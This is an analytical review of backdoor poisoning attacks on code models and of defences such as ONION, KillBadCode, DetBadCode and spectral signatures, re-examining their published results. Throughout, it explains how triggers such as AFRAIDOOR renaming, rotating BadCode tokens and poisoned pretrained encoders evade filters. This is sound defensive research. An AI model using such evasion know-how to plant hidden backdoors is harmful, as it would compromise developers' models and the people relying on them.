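Suppose that a new name appears four times in a function of 101 tokens and 108 nats. Its first appearance has a surprise of 8 nats, and the other three have 1 nat each. If ONION deletes the first appearance, the second becomes the first, and its surprise rises from 1 nat to 8. The deletion removes 8 nats and adds 7, so the total falls by only 1. This is slightly less than the average per token, so the score is −0.002. Deleting a later appearance also removes 1 nat, so none of the four appearances gets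 a positive score, even though the name is unusual.

A filter could avoid this by deleting or replacing every occurrence of a name at once. It could also use a language model with a short context. A 4-gram model predicts each token from only the previous three, so it would give the name a low probability almost every time. The weakness therefore depends on the filter as well as the trigger.

AFRAIDOOR, the attack that gives each function its own set of replacement names, should benefit the most from repetition. Yang and colleagues did not measure this effect separately, so its importance in their results can only be inferred. Renaming also removes the original name, whereas inserting dead code only adds text. The original name contributed to the function's perplexity too, so renaming changes perplexity only by the difference between the two names' contributions. Perplexity may even fall if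 the old name was rarer than the new one.

### The part of the poison that isn't in the text

A training sample consists of an input x and an output y. By the rules of probability, the logarithm of its probability has two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

A likelihood filter estimates the first part, which describes how ordinary the text is. The attacker manipulates the second, which describes how well the output fits the text. For example, labeling a defective function that contains `rb` as "not defective" teaches the model the backdoor, while labeling the same function "defective" teaches it to ignore `rb`. The filter gives both samples the same score because their text is identical.

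This puts a limit on every filter that uses the text alone, however good its language model. Let P be the distribution of poisoned texts and Q the distribution of clean ones. For any rule that decides which texts to flag,

recall − false positive rate ≤ max over A of [P(A) − Q(A)]

where A ranges over all possible sets of texts. The quantity on the right is called the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. If the attacker could make poisoned functions follow the same distribution as clean functions, this distance would be zero. Any filter would then flag the same share of both, and a developer could do just as well by choosing samples at random.

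The triggers described so far fall well short of that limit. The suffix `rb` is very rare in clean C functions, so a developer who knew about it could write a one-line search with nearly perfect recall and few false positives. The difficulty is knowing which of thousands of rare patterns to search for. The limit would apply only to a trigger that appears about as often in clean code as in poisoned samples, and such a trigger would be a poor predictor of any particular output.

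An attacker can also keep the poison out of the developer's dataset. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* describes an attack on code encoders, the pre-trained models that developers download and then train further for their own task. If the encoder is poisoned, the finished model inherits the backdoor even when the developer's own data is clean, so a filter on that data would have nothing to find. The average attack success rate was 91.62%. Popular defences also failed to detect triggers in the model's inputs, but that finding concerns defences in general, so it is only weak evidence about likelihood filters.

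### ONION's results with CodeGPT

Yang and colleagues tested ONION on two tasks, describing a Python function in English and predicting its name. For each function with a trigger, they ranked all the tokens by ONION's score, took as many from the top as the trigger contained, and counted how many of those were part of the trigger. This favors ONION, since a developer wouldn't know how long the trigger was.

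They also repeated the test using CodeGPT, CodeBERT, and the poisoned model itself to compute the perplexity.

| Task and trigger | CodeGPT | CodeBERT | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising: fixed dead code | 41.58% | 29.42% | 29.50% |
| Summarising: grammatical dead code | 21.33% | 22.74% | 27.12% |
| Summarising: AFRAIDOOR | 13.22% | 21.56% | 19.22% |
| Naming: fixed dead code | 15.75% | 16.33% | 36.25% |
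| Naming: grammatical dead code | 21.33% | 18.48% | 32.45% |
| Naming: AFRAIDOOR | 13.22% | 15.64% | 22.53% |

AFRAIDOOR has the lowest detection rate in every comparison, which suggests its triggers are harder to find, but the margin varies widely. With CodeGPT on the summarising task, ONION's detection rate for the fixed trigger was more than three times its rate for AFRAIDOOR. On the naming task the difference was only 2.5 percentage points, and with CodeBERT it was smaller still.

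The baseline for these percentages is a random ranking, which would score, on average, the trigger's share of the function's tokens. The fixed trigger, `if random() < 0: raise Exception("Fail")`, has about 12 tokens and the functions average a little under 130, so chance would give roughly 9%. ONION scored nearly five times that on summarising but less than twice that on naming. Yang and colleagues don't report what share of a function's tokens AFRAIDOOR's names make up. If it is about an eighth, which is plausible for names that recur, 13.22% is no better than chance.

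These figures may be unreliable. With CodeGPT, AFRAIDOOR has the same result on both tasks to two decimal places, and so does grammatical dead code. A copying error seems more likely than identical inputs, which would also produce identical results because CodeGPT doesn't depend on the task. The inputs differ slightly, since one task hides the function's name and the other hides its description, and the figure for fixed dead code changes from 41.58% on one task to 15.75% on the other.

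The introduction to the same preprint appears to attribute another defence's results to ONION. It reports that ONION detected 2.55% of AFRAIDOOR's triggers, 91.30% of fixed ones and 89.00% of grammatical ones, which makes ONION look far better at separating the triggers. Elsewhere, the paper gives almost the same figures (2.66%, 91.30% and 89.00%) for *spectral signatures*, a method that examines a model's internal representations. Anyone who needs exact figures should check them against the journal version, which Yang and colleagues published in January 2024.

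### ONION's results with CodeLlama

Sun and colleagues tested ONION as a way to clean training data, using CodeLlama to compute perplexity. They used five kinds of trigger on four tasks and poisoned 1% of each training set. For defect detection, ONION's recall averaged 25.08% and its false positive rate averaged 69.19%. At those rates, a developer filtering the Devign dataset would discard about 15,000 clean functions and catch about 55 of the 219 poisoned ones.

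The other tasks were no more encouraging. Average recall was 26% for detecting duplicate code, 43% for code search and 32% for code repair, with false positive rates between 63% and 80%. Averaging over the tasks instead shows how each kind of trigger fared:

| Trigger | Average recall | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BadCode, one token | 42% | 72% |
| BadCode, five tokens in rotation | 31% | 65% |
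| Fixed dead code | 28% | 69% |
| Grammatical dead code | 28% | 69% |
| Renamed identifier | 29% | 81% |

ONION had its highest recall for the single BadCode token and its lowest for grammatical dead code, nearly the reverse of the results for human readers. Students had spotted almost all the functions with dead code and fewer than half of those with a BadCode token. ONION's low recall for dead code could be because the tokens in a dead statement are predictable from one another.

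But the details of the experiment make such comparisons risky. Recall was lower than the false positive rate in all 20 combinations of trigger and task. This is odd, because a poisoned function still contains nearly all its original tokens, so the filter should flag it about as often as a clean one. If recall and false positive rate were defined in the usual way, the developer could improve the filter by keeping everything it flagged and discarding the rest. For defect detection, that would give a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 31%. It seems more likely that a poisoned function was counted as detected only if ONION picked out the trigger itself, while a clean function was counted as a false alarm if ONION picked out anything.

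The false positive rates also vary more than they should. ONION scores each function separately, so its error rate on clean functions should hardly depend on how the attacker changed the other 1%. On the duplicate-code task, however, the rate was 34% for one trigger and 82% for another. The threshold or some other part of the procedure may have changed between runs. For defect detection, the published precision (the share of flagged samples that are really poisoned) averages 8.26%, but the reported recall and false positive rate would give about 0.4% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

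ONION still fails as a filter for training data, because a false positive rate of 60% or 70% would be unacceptable at any recall. But we can't conclude from the experiment that natural-looking triggers are harder for ONION to find than crude ones.

### When deleting a few tokens is enough

ONION does much better at disabling triggers at deployment. Yang and colleagues deleted the one to five most suspicious tokens from each triggered input before passing it to the model. They counted a success whenever the model no longer gave the attacker's output. For fixed dead-code triggers, the success rate was close to 100% on both tasks, even when they deleted only one token.

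This is compatible with the table of rankings, because a filter can disable a trigger while overlooking most of it. ONION found just 15.75% of the fixed trigger on the naming task, or about two of its 12 tokens. If one of those two is at the top of the list, deleting it breaks up the exact sequence that the model learned during training.

Grammatical dead code was more resistant. Deleting one token disabled it in only 3.33% of cases on the summarising task, compared with 74.93% on the naming task. Disabling it in more than 95% of cases took two deletions for naming and five for summarising. The extra deletions are unsurprising, because a model that has learned to respond to many versions of a statement may also respond to one with a token missing. It's less clear why the tasks differ so much, since in the table of rankings the CodeGPT figures for this trigger are the same on both tasks, and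 those for the other two models differ by only 4 or 5 percentage points.

Against AFRAIDOOR, ONION's success rate stayed far lower, and going from one deletion to five made no significant difference. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that AFRAIDOOR can bypass the filter. It can in this test, but ONION's task is much harder against AFRAIDOOR than against dead code. A function with five renamed variables that each appear three times has 15 altered tokens. Even with a perfect ranking, five deletions would leave ten of them in place, which might be enough to activate the backdoor. Testing whether the filter can detect the names would require removing every occurrence of each suspicious name, or counting how often a renamed variable ranks first.

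Deleting tokens can also damage clean code, which this measure does not capture. A function may no longer be valid code if it loses a bracket, whereas a film review still makes sense without an adjective. Yang and colleagues measured whether deletion stopped the attack, but did not report how deleting the same number of tokens from clean functions affected the model's descriptions or names. A developer would need to know this before filtering a working model's inputs.

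### Natural triggers or noisy code?

Almost any reader can see that dead code doesn't belong, so a natural appearance can't explain why ONION fails to catch it. By this standard, much of the failure comes from the noisiness of code and from ONION's own design. Rare harmless names cause false alarms even in a dataset with no poison. Differences in length make a common threshold unreliable for every kind of trigger. Tokens that predict each other hide a clumsy dead statement from ONION at least as well as a subtle one, and arguably better than a single added token.

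The evidence that naturalness adds to the problem is weaker. It consists mainly of AFRAIDOOR's lower scores in the CodeGPT rankings and its resistance to a few deletions. But AFRAIDOOR differs from dead code in two ways. Its replacement names may look more ordinary, although the search that picks them doesn't require this, and they are spread across the function rather than confined to one statement. Giving the same variables obviously strange names would separate the two effects. If ONION missed those names too, AFRAIDOOR's success would come from repetition and spread, and a filter that handled whole names could remove much of that advantage.

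BadCode is a purer test of a small, fairly ordinary edit, and ONION's recall for it was no worse than for dead code. This weakens the claim that such triggers are invisible because they look natural, though it doesn't show that the filter can find them reliably, given how the recall figures seem to have been counted. The worked example also weakens that claim, because its 8-nat trigger is quite surprising and only a harmless name scores higher. That name may appear in just one function, while the attacker has to repeat the trigger across many, so a filter that adds up scores over the whole dataset could rank the trigger above the name.

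## The case that poisoning still disturbs the naturalness of code

Sun and colleagues built a filter, KillBadCode, that exploits an attacker's need to repeat a trigger across many training samples. They accept that a perplexity threshold cannot cleanly separate poisoned functions from clean ones, so the filter adds up each token's effect on perplexity over the whole dataset.

They first checked that triggers make code less natural. They trained an n-gram model on a few clean C functions from Devign, then inserted either `rb` or the dead statement `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");`. Both triggers shifted the whole perplexity distribution upwards, and the dead statement shifted it further because it has more tokens, but the clean and poisoned distributions still overlapped. The description suggests that the model was trained on the same functions that were then altered. If so, the test exaggerates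 the shift, because almost any edit to text from the training set will raise its perplexity.

Programmers also leave dead code in their own work, so Sun and colleagues compared 20 clean functions containing dead code with 20 poisoned ones. On their perplexity scale, the programmers' dead code lowered a function's score by 0.267, making the function more predictable, while the attacker's raised it by 0.150. They attribute the difference to programmers writing dead code that fits its context. However, their example of harmless dead code prints "No discount applied" when a discount type is "none", which looks like it could run. The difference in scores may therefore partly reflect a difference between useful and useless statements.

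### How KillBadCode works

The method has five steps:

1. Train a 4-gram model on about 2,000 functions known to be clean, in the same programming language as the dataset.
2. Split every function in the suspect dataset into tokens. The tokenizer has to break up names, so that the `rb` in `x_rb` counts as a token of its own.
3. Compute each function's cross-entropy, then delete one token at a time and compute it again. Whenever it falls, record the size of the fall.
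4. Add up the falls for identical tokens across the dataset.
5. Take the ten tokens with the largest totals and discard every function that contains any of them.

If H(s) is the cross-entropy of function s, and s∖i is the same function without its i-th token, the total for a token t is

S(t) = Σ max(0, H(s) − H(s∖i))

where the sum covers every place that t appears in the dataset.

KillBadCode discards the whole function because deleting only the trigger would leave the attacker's output in place. In the running example, a defective function would lose its `rb` but keep the label "not defective".

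Totals change the ranking in the example from the discussion of ONION. In a function of 101 tokens, the trigger carried 8 nats of surprise and a harmless name carried 9. Deleting the trigger lowers the cross-entropy by 0.069 and deleting the name lowers it by 0.079, so the name looks more suspicious. But if the attacker has put the same trigger in 219 similar functions, the reductions from deleting it add up to about 15.2. The harmless name would have to appear in about 190 functions to match that total.

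Sun and colleagues found the same reversal in their data. The harmless name `hex` outscored `rb` in a single function, but `rb` had a much larger total over the whole dataset.

### Why pooling helps

Suppose that the effect of deleting a harmless token varies between functions with a standard deviation of σ, and that the average effect of deleting the trigger is higher by d × σ. Over n independent functions, the trigger's total is higher by n × d × σ. The random variation in the total grows more slowly, to √n × σ, because high and low values partly cancel. Measured in standard deviations, the trigger's advantage is

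n·d·σ / (√n·σ) = d·√n

With d = 0.2, a developer can learn very little from a single function. If the effects follow a normal distribution, even the best threshold would flag trigger tokens only 8 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Over 219 poisoned functions, the difference grows to 0.2 × √219, or about 3 standard deviations. A harmless token has roughly a 1 in 650 chance of scoring as high. Since a large dataset contains thousands of different tokens, several would score that high by chance, and the trigger still might not rank in the top ten.

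KillBadCode needs a larger effect than this calculation suggests, because it records only the falls in cross-entropy and ignores the rises. The rises and falls for a harmless token therefore don't cancel, and its total keeps growing with every appearance. With d = 0.2 and a harmless average of zero, any harmless token that appeared in more than about 280 functions would outrank a trigger that appeared in 219. Common tokens don't usually cause this problem with the 4-gram model, because deleting them tends to make the code less predictable.

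In the published example, the trigger `rb` had a large enough effect to stand out from other tokens. The 4-gram model gave it an average score of 0.0490, more than 12 times the next-highest score, 0.0039 for `L`.

Pooling also requires the poisoned samples to share a token that the filter can detect. If the attacker rotates among five tokens, each appears in only about 44 of the 219 functions, and the advantage in the calculation above drops from 3 standard deviations to 1.3. Grammatical dead code varies from sample to sample but reuses words like `if` and `print`, which are also common in clean code. AFRAIDOOR's samples may share no token, and Sun and colleagues didn't test that attack.

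There is some evidence that variety does defeat the filter. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) added varied fragments of real code to a tenth of a dataset to make it useless for unauthorised training. They report that the fragments remained effective against defences that included KillBadCode.

### Results in 20 tests

Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on the same five triggers and four tasks as ONION, again with 1% of the training samples poisoned. They report a recall of 100% in all 20 combinations. The false positive rate varied considerably:

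| Trigger | Defect detection | Duplicate code | Code search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCode, one token | 3.81% | 2.50% | 1.11% | 0.53% |
| BadCode, five tokens in rotation | 5.18% | 11.98% | 1.38% | 1.44% |
| Fixed dead code | 3.03% | 2.86% | 3.10% | 1.53% |
| Grammatical dead code | 14.88% | 12.39% | 4.69% | 2.67% |
| Renamed identifier | 23.43% | 15.58% | 20.31% | 3.77% |

The abstract gives an average false positive rate of 8.30%, but the 20 published values average 6.8%. Both are far below ONION's 63% to 80%. KillBadCode is also much faster, taking 5 to 43 minutes per dataset instead of many hours.

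The false positive rate never exceeded 4% for triggers that are the same in every sample. It was highest for renamed identifiers, probably because the tokenizer breaks a name into ordinary pieces. For example, if the trigger were `testo_init`, one piece might be `init`, and discarding every function that contained it would remove a lot of clean code.

The filter also stopped the backdoors from working. For defect detection, it cut the average attack success rate from 99.24% to 33.53%, close to the clean baseline of 30.82%. Accuracy on clean functions fell only slightly, from 61.90% to 61.65%. For StarCoder-1B, a larger code model, the attack success rate after filtering was 57.36%, close to the 57.79% measured when the model was trained on clean data.

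The code-repair results are hard to reconcile with perfect recall. In this task, the attacker's output was a specific malicious program that models trained on clean data never produced. If the filter had removed every poisoned sample, the retrained model should never have produced it either. But it still did for 15.18% of inputs triggered with the rotating BadCode tokens and 3.19% of those triggered with grammatical dead code. Some poisoned samples may have survived the filter, or the recall figures may come from a different run.

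Other researchers have reproduced the high recall for simple triggers. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* reports that KillBadCode caught 100% of samples with fixed or grammatical triggers in most of the datasets tested. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) attacked the component that looks up example code for a code-writing model. With "file" or "get" as the target word, KillBadCode caught every sample from the older baseline attacks. The paper warns, however, that high recall doesn't prove that a filter has found the real trigger, because a filter that picks a common token can remove a poisoned function that merely contains that token.

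### Most of the discarded code is clean

With a single BadCode token, KillBadCode's false positive rate for defect detection was 3.81%. At that rate, KillBadCode would discard all 219 poisoned functions in the Devign training set along with about 824 of the 21,635 clean ones. Only 21% of the discarded functions would be poisoned, yet Sun and colleagues report a precision of 96.42%.

The discrepancy comes from the share of poisoned samples in the dataset. If that share is π, the recall is R and the false positive rate is F, then

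precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With R = 100% and F = 3.81%, the precision is 21% when π is 1% and 96.3% when π is 50%. The published figure therefore seems to be based on roughly equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples, although the experiments are described as poisoning only 1% of the training data.

"False positive rate" could also mean the share of discarded samples that are clean, as it seems to in the study of human readers by Yang and colleagues. The rate and the precision would then add up to 100%, but the published values for renamed identifiers in code search, 20.31% and 83.36%, add up to 103.67%. Equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples would give a precision of 83.12%, which is much closer to the published value. Most rows of the results fit this explanation, but not all.

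If the false positive rates are right, filtering out renamed identifiers would remove far more clean functions than poisoned ones. For defect detection, the filter would discard about 5,070 clean functions to catch 219 poisoned ones, and for code search about 50,600 to catch 2,518.

A developer might still accept those losses. For defect detection, the renaming filter discarded nearly a quarter of the clean functions, but the retrained model's accuracy fell only from 62.79% to 61.96%. The developer couldn't treat a discarded function as evidence that its author had planted a backdoor, though, because about 96% of the discarded functions would be clean.

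She also can't use KillBadCode to determine whether the dataset was poisoned. It always picks the ten tokens with the largest totals, so it discards functions even from a clean dataset. But she could read ten tokens much faster than 1,000 functions. If one total was far above the rest, as with `rb`, she would have good reason to investigate.

### Why the simplest language model worked best

Larger language models predict code better than a 4-gram model, so one might expect them to make better filters. When Sun and colleagues ran KillBadCode with three different models on defect-detection data poisoned with BadCode, they found the opposite:

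| Language model | Recall | False positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram | 100% | 3.81% | 20 minutes |
| CodeBERT | 59.87% | 65.24% | 6 hours 33 minutes |
| CodeLlama | 100% | 92.87% | 21 hours 18 minutes |

CodeBERT did no better than discarding functions at random. CodeLlama caught every poisoned function, but only by discarding nearly the whole dataset. Its ten tokens must have included something that almost every C function contains. That could be the underscore that joins `rb` to a name. If so, the perfect recall doesn't mean that CodeLlama identified `rb`.

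Pooling alone isn't enough. On data poisoned with the same kind of trigger, ONION with CodeLlama had a false positive rate of 67.64% without pooling and an even higher rate with it. Much of KillBadCode's success must therefore come from the 4-gram model.

Sun and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a single unfamiliar token disrupts a model's predictions more when the model uses less of a function as context.

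This is plausible for renamed variables, which become predictable only to a model with a long context. For such a model, deleting `rb` from one occurrence of `x_rb` also makes that occurrence inconsistent with the others.

But the explanation is incomplete. CodeLlama predicts each token from what comes before it, so a long context doesn't necessarily make a strange token likely when it first appears. Sun and colleagues support their explanation with average scores for individual tokens, but the tokens they list include `getInstance` and `LinearLayout`, which look like Java, while the comparison of the three models used C.

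The models also differ in their training data. The 4-gram model was trained on about 2,000 clean functions, and Sun and colleagues report that these didn't contain the trigger tokens. CodeBERT and CodeLlama were trained on far larger collections of code, where `rb` is a standard mode for opening a binary file. The 4-gram model may work well mainly because it assigns low probability to any token missing from its small training set. KillBadCode would then be detecting tokens that are common in the suspect data but absent from the clean sample.

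A later experiment supports this interpretation. In *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (2025), an extended version of the KillBadCode paper, Yuan, Sun and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the supposedly clean functions used to train the 4-gram model, which is ten functions in a sample of 2,000. Recall on the code-repair task fell from 100% to 0.11%. The model's context was as short as before, so the best explanation for the failure is that the trigger was no longer new to the model.

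The clean sample can come from a different source than the suspect data. On the duplicate-code task, using clean functions from a different Java dataset raised the false positive rate only from 2.50% to 3.81% and left recall at 100%. This is a little surprising, since Hindle and colleagues found that n-gram models predict code from unfamiliar projects less well. But it makes sense if the clean sample mainly needs to be free of the trigger.

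Training a small neural network on the same 2,000 functions would help separate the two explanations. If the network also found `rb`, the restricted training data would matter more than the short context. A developer could also skip the language model and compare how often each token appears in the suspect and clean data. If that worked as well as KillBadCode, the filter's success would have little to do with how well `rb` fits its surroundings.

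### Checking the output as well as the text

The biggest change in the extended paper is a pair of checks meant to discard fewer clean functions. Yuan and colleagues call the new version DetBadCode. As before, it first uses the 4-gram model to find ten suspicious tokens.

The first check is whether a token appears disproportionately with one label. For a defect detector, this uses the ratio

log [ P(t | not defective) / P(t | defective) ]

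where each probability is the token's share of all tokens in functions with that label. A harmless token that is equally common in both groups scores near zero. The trigger `rb` scores high because the attacker gives the label "not defective" to every function containing it. DetBadCode also uses a second measure of how far the two distributions differ, and it drops tokens whose association with a label isn't statistically strong.

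The second check tests whether DetBadCode can remove the suspicious token, or the statement containing it, from an individual function without stopping the code from compiling. For names, DetBadCode also uses CodeBERT to test whether the removal changes the meaning. Removing `rb` from `get_credential_rb` leaves `get_credential`, which means much the same, so the token looks like an unnecessary addition. DetBadCode keeps a function if none of its suspicious tokens can be removed this way.

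On the defect-detection task, recall stayed at 100% and the false positive rates fell:

| Checks used | Grammatical dead code | Renamed identifier |
|---|---|---|
| None (KillBadCode) | 14.88% | 23.43% |
| Removability only | 12.31% | 21.79% |
| Labels only | 7.77% | 17.79% |
| Both (DetBadCode) | 2.04% | 14.41% |

The label check contributed more than the removability check, and it uses the relationship between the text and its output, which perplexity filters ignore. DetBadCode therefore combines two methods. The language model narrows thousands of tokens down to ten, and the labels help determine which of the ten are suspicious.

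Even with both checks, a false positive rate of 14.41% would mean discarding about 3,100 clean functions from Devign to catch 219 poisoned ones. For grammatical dead code, the number of clean functions discarded would fall from about 3,200 to about 440, so about a third of the discarded functions would be poisoned.

The checks helped less on tasks without simple labels. Averaged over the three triggers tested on each task, the false positive rate fell from 8.79% to 6.46% for code search and from 2.63% to 1.97% for code repair. The published label formula compares two classes, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it for these tasks.

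Yuan and colleagues also tested a trigger designed to fit its surroundings. A language model proposes statements to fill a gap in a function, and a person selects which ones to use. On the defect-detection data, the filter still detected 94.22% of the poisoned samples, but it also flagged 23.52% of the clean ones. They attribute the high false positive rate to the trigger containing more tokens related to its context. A trigger that fits its context is therefore harder to separate from clean code.

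DetBadCode examines only code, so it would miss a trigger in a comment. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be less effective against triggers that change the coding style, since these may not add a specific token whose effects DetBadCode could sum.

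## The case for examining the model instead of the text's likelihood

KillBadCode works only if the poisoned samples share a token, and AFRAIDOOR's may not. But they must have something in common, or the developer's model couldn't learn to give them all the same output. The third position on detection is that because a backdoor is something a model has learned, a developer should look for it in the numbers the model computes from each sample, or in how the model's output changes when she edits the input.

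Examining the model also uses each sample's label, which a likelihood filter ignores even though it affects what a model learns. The main drawback is that the defender needs a trained model to examine, and for some methods must train it on the suspect data.

The five methods below differ in what they need:

| Method | What it examines | Suspect training data | Access to the model | Known-clean samples |
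|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | The direction in which samples differ most | Needed | Internal representations | Not needed |
| Activation clustering | Groups of similar samples | Needed | Internal representations | Not needed |
| CodeDetector | Tokens that drive the output | Needed | Gradients | Needed to test suspicious tokens |
| OSeqL | Lines whose removal changes the output | Not needed | Queries only | Not needed |
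| EliBadCode | Names that force a particular output | Not needed | Weights and gradients | Needed |

### How spectral signatures work

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it produces an output. Spectral signatures is a method for finding samples whose representations are unusual in the same way. Tran, Li and Madry devised it for image classifiers in 2018, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted it to code. It has five steps:

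1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Compute the representation R(x) of every sample, and the average representation R̄.
3. Subtract the average from each representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
4. Find the top right singular vector of M, which is the direction v in which the representations vary most.
5. Score each sample by how far it lies from the average in that direction, remove the samples with the highest scores, and retrain the model.

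The score is

s(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Suppose 95 clean samples lie at 0 along this direction and 5 poisoned ones lie at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean sample scores 0.25 and each poisoned one scores 90.25. With real data, the two groups overlap. If ε is the fraction of samples that are poisoned, the method's theory requires a cutoff with less than a fraction ε of the clean samples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples below it.

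The developer has to guess ε, because the standard procedure removes 1.5 times as many samples as she thinks are poisoned.

The method also assumes that the trigger accounts for the largest variation in the data, which depends on the poisoning rate. If Δ is the distance between the average clean and poisoned representations, the poison adds this much variance along the line between them:

ε(1 − ε)Δ²

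If ordinary code has a standard deviation of 1 in its most variable direction and varies little in the trigger's direction, the trigger dominates only when Δ is more than about 4.6 at a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 14 at 0.5%. A trigger that doesn't dominate may still be visible in the second or tenth most variable direction, so Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi use the top k singular vectors instead of just one.

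They also found that detection depended on which representation of the code they examined. In a test with 10,000 samples, 5% of which contained fixed dead code, neither a simple list of the words in each function nor the model's initial encoding of its tokens separated the poisoned samples from the clean ones. The output of the model's encoder, which combines the tokens into a representation of the whole function, did separate them. This is good evidence that a trained model can reveal a trigger that a list of words does not. But the encoder output didn't separate the samples for a second model with a different design, so they had to use the vectors that the model draws on as it produces each word of its answer.

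### AFRAIDOOR on two tasks

Yang and colleagues tested spectral signatures on the same data as ONION, taking the representations from CodeBERT's encoder. They poisoned 5% of 300,000 training samples and removed the 15,000 samples with the highest scores. Since that equals the number of poisoned samples, the share of removed samples that were poisoned is also the recall. The averages over one, two and three singular vectors were:

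| Trigger | Summarising | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 94.71% | 89.34% |
| Grammatical dead code | 94.97% | 74.51% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 1.42% | 29.81% |

Picking 15,000 samples at random would catch 5% of the poison. Against AFRAIDOOR, spectral signatures caught about six times as much on the naming task but less than random picking would on the summarising task. The direction the method found for summarising must therefore reflect some difference between functions other than poisoning, and AFRAIDOOR's samples look slightly more typical than clean ones along that direction.

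This fits the attack's design, because names associated with the target output should place the poisoned functions close to clean functions with similar outputs. In the formula, this means Δ is small.

However, the result is sensitive to the cutoff. With one singular vector on the summarising task, removing 50% more samples raised recall from 1.16% to 15.4%, so more than a quarter of the additional 7,500 samples must have been poisoned. Many of AFRAIDOOR's samples were just below the first cutoff.

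Detection also tended to get worse at lower poisoning rates, as the variance formula predicts. On the naming task, recall for AFRAIDOOR fell from 25.39% at a rate of 5% to 1.56% at 0.5%. For grammatical dead code it fell from 86.80% to zero. (These figures come from a separate set of runs, which is presumably why the results at 5% don't quite match the averages above.)

### What attack success after filtering measures

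Yang and colleagues then retrained the models on the filtered data. AFRAIDOOR still succeeded on 92.98% of triggered inputs on the summarising task and 77.05% on the naming task. The success rate for fixed triggers, averaged over both tasks, fell from 100% to 10.47%.

Filtering probably didn't remove the backdoor for fixed triggers. The developer in this experiment uses spectral signatures twice, first to clean the training data and then to screen the inputs to the retrained model. An attack succeeds only if the input passes the screening and the model then produces the attacker's output. On the naming task, the detector found 87.24% of the fixed triggers in the training data and missed 12.76%. The attack success rate after filtering was also 12.76%, for both CodeBERT and CodeT5. If the detector also missed 12.76% of the inputs containing triggers, then every input it missed still activated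 the backdoor.

That is plausible, because missing 12.76% of the poison leaves about 1,900 poisoned samples in the training set. The other results for dead code show nearly the same pattern. Spectral signatures protected these models mainly by blocking inputs, so a developer who cleaned her data but didn't screen inputs would still have had a working backdoor in her model.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* supports this reading. It calculates attack success only for the triggered inputs that the detector lets through. With the settings common in earlier work, fixed triggers succeeded on 98.25% of those inputs at a 5% poisoning rate, and grammatical triggers succeeded on all of them. Most of the difference between these rates and 10.47% comes from this choice of denominator.

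### Better settings for spectral signatures

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* mainly tested whether those common settings work well. They use ten singular vectors and remove 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned. It compared them with 28 alternatives on the summarising task, varying the number of vectors, the model that supplies the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). It tested each one against three types of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

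The paper reports that the usual settings were suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, and that the best alternative reduced attack success by an average of 41.67 percentage points. However, its table shows a difference in attack success in only five scenarios. The largest difference was for grammatical dead code at a 5% rate, where attack success fell from 100% to 4.29%. At a 10% rate, the same trigger still succeeded 99.02% of the time with the best settings.

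A developer couldn't expect to match these results, because the researchers chose the best settings after measuring how well each one stopped the attack, which requires knowing the trigger. The paper recommends an easier way to choose settings, using the share of the remaining samples that are clean, because this share tracks attack success better than recall does. But a developer can't calculate it without knowing which samples are poisoned. Some of the improvement came from deleting more data. Average attack success was 78% with 10% of the data removed and 67% with 15% removed.

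At a poisoning rate of 1%, using more singular vectors could be useful in practice. Attack success averaged 97.80% with one to three vectors and 10.80% with ten or more. A rare trigger may not be among the largest sources of variation, which would explain the difference. The paper also recommends fewer vectors at higher poisoning rates, but the evidence for this is weak. At 5%, attack success averaged 75.86% with one to three vectors and 82.23% with ten or more, each with a margin of error of more than 10 points.

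To use the pattern, a developer needs some idea of the poisoning rate. The paper suggests checking whether a model performs suspiciously well on test data from the same source as the training data. When 10% of the test samples were poisoned, a poisoned model scored about 26 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the expected text, compared with 17.69 for the original model. This check would work only if the attacker had also poisoned the test data, and only at high poisoning rates.

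### Why the detection rates for AFRAIDOOR conflict

In a test published in 2025, Ye and colleagues found that spectral signatures detected 81.68% of AFRAIDOOR's samples on CodeT5. The gap between this rate and 1.42%, or even 29.81%, suggests that detectability is not a fixed property of the attack.

The detector's success can depend heavily on the task. With the same attack and poisoning rate, Yang and colleagues found about 20 times as many poisoned samples on the naming task as on the summarising task. But the detector can also work well on summarising. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested it on that task, with almost the same target sentence and the same 5% poisoning rate. The paper reports that with the best settings and 15% of the data removed, 99.67% of the remaining samples were clean. The other 0.33% would be about 0.28% of the original dataset, so the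 detector must have removed roughly 94% of AFRAIDOOR's samples, compared with about 15% if the same amount of data had been removed at random.

The same paper reports that AFRAIDOOR never succeeded on inputs that passed the filter at a 5% rate, with either the usual or the best settings. Fixed dead code succeeded 28.07% of the time with the best settings, even though less of its poison survived filtering. The paper infers that AFRAIDOOR needs more surviving samples to plant its backdoor, which would put the attacker at a disadvantage.

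The settings are a better explanation for the difference between 94% and 1.42% than the task, target or rate, which were nearly the same as in Yang and colleagues' test. Yang and colleagues used at most three singular vectors and removed no more than 7.5% of the data. They also took the representations from CodeBERT, whichever model they were attacking. In the tuning study, CodeT5's representations gave somewhat better protection against AFRAIDOOR, although the uncertainty was too large to be confident of that. This could help explain the high rate Ye and colleagues found on CodeT5.

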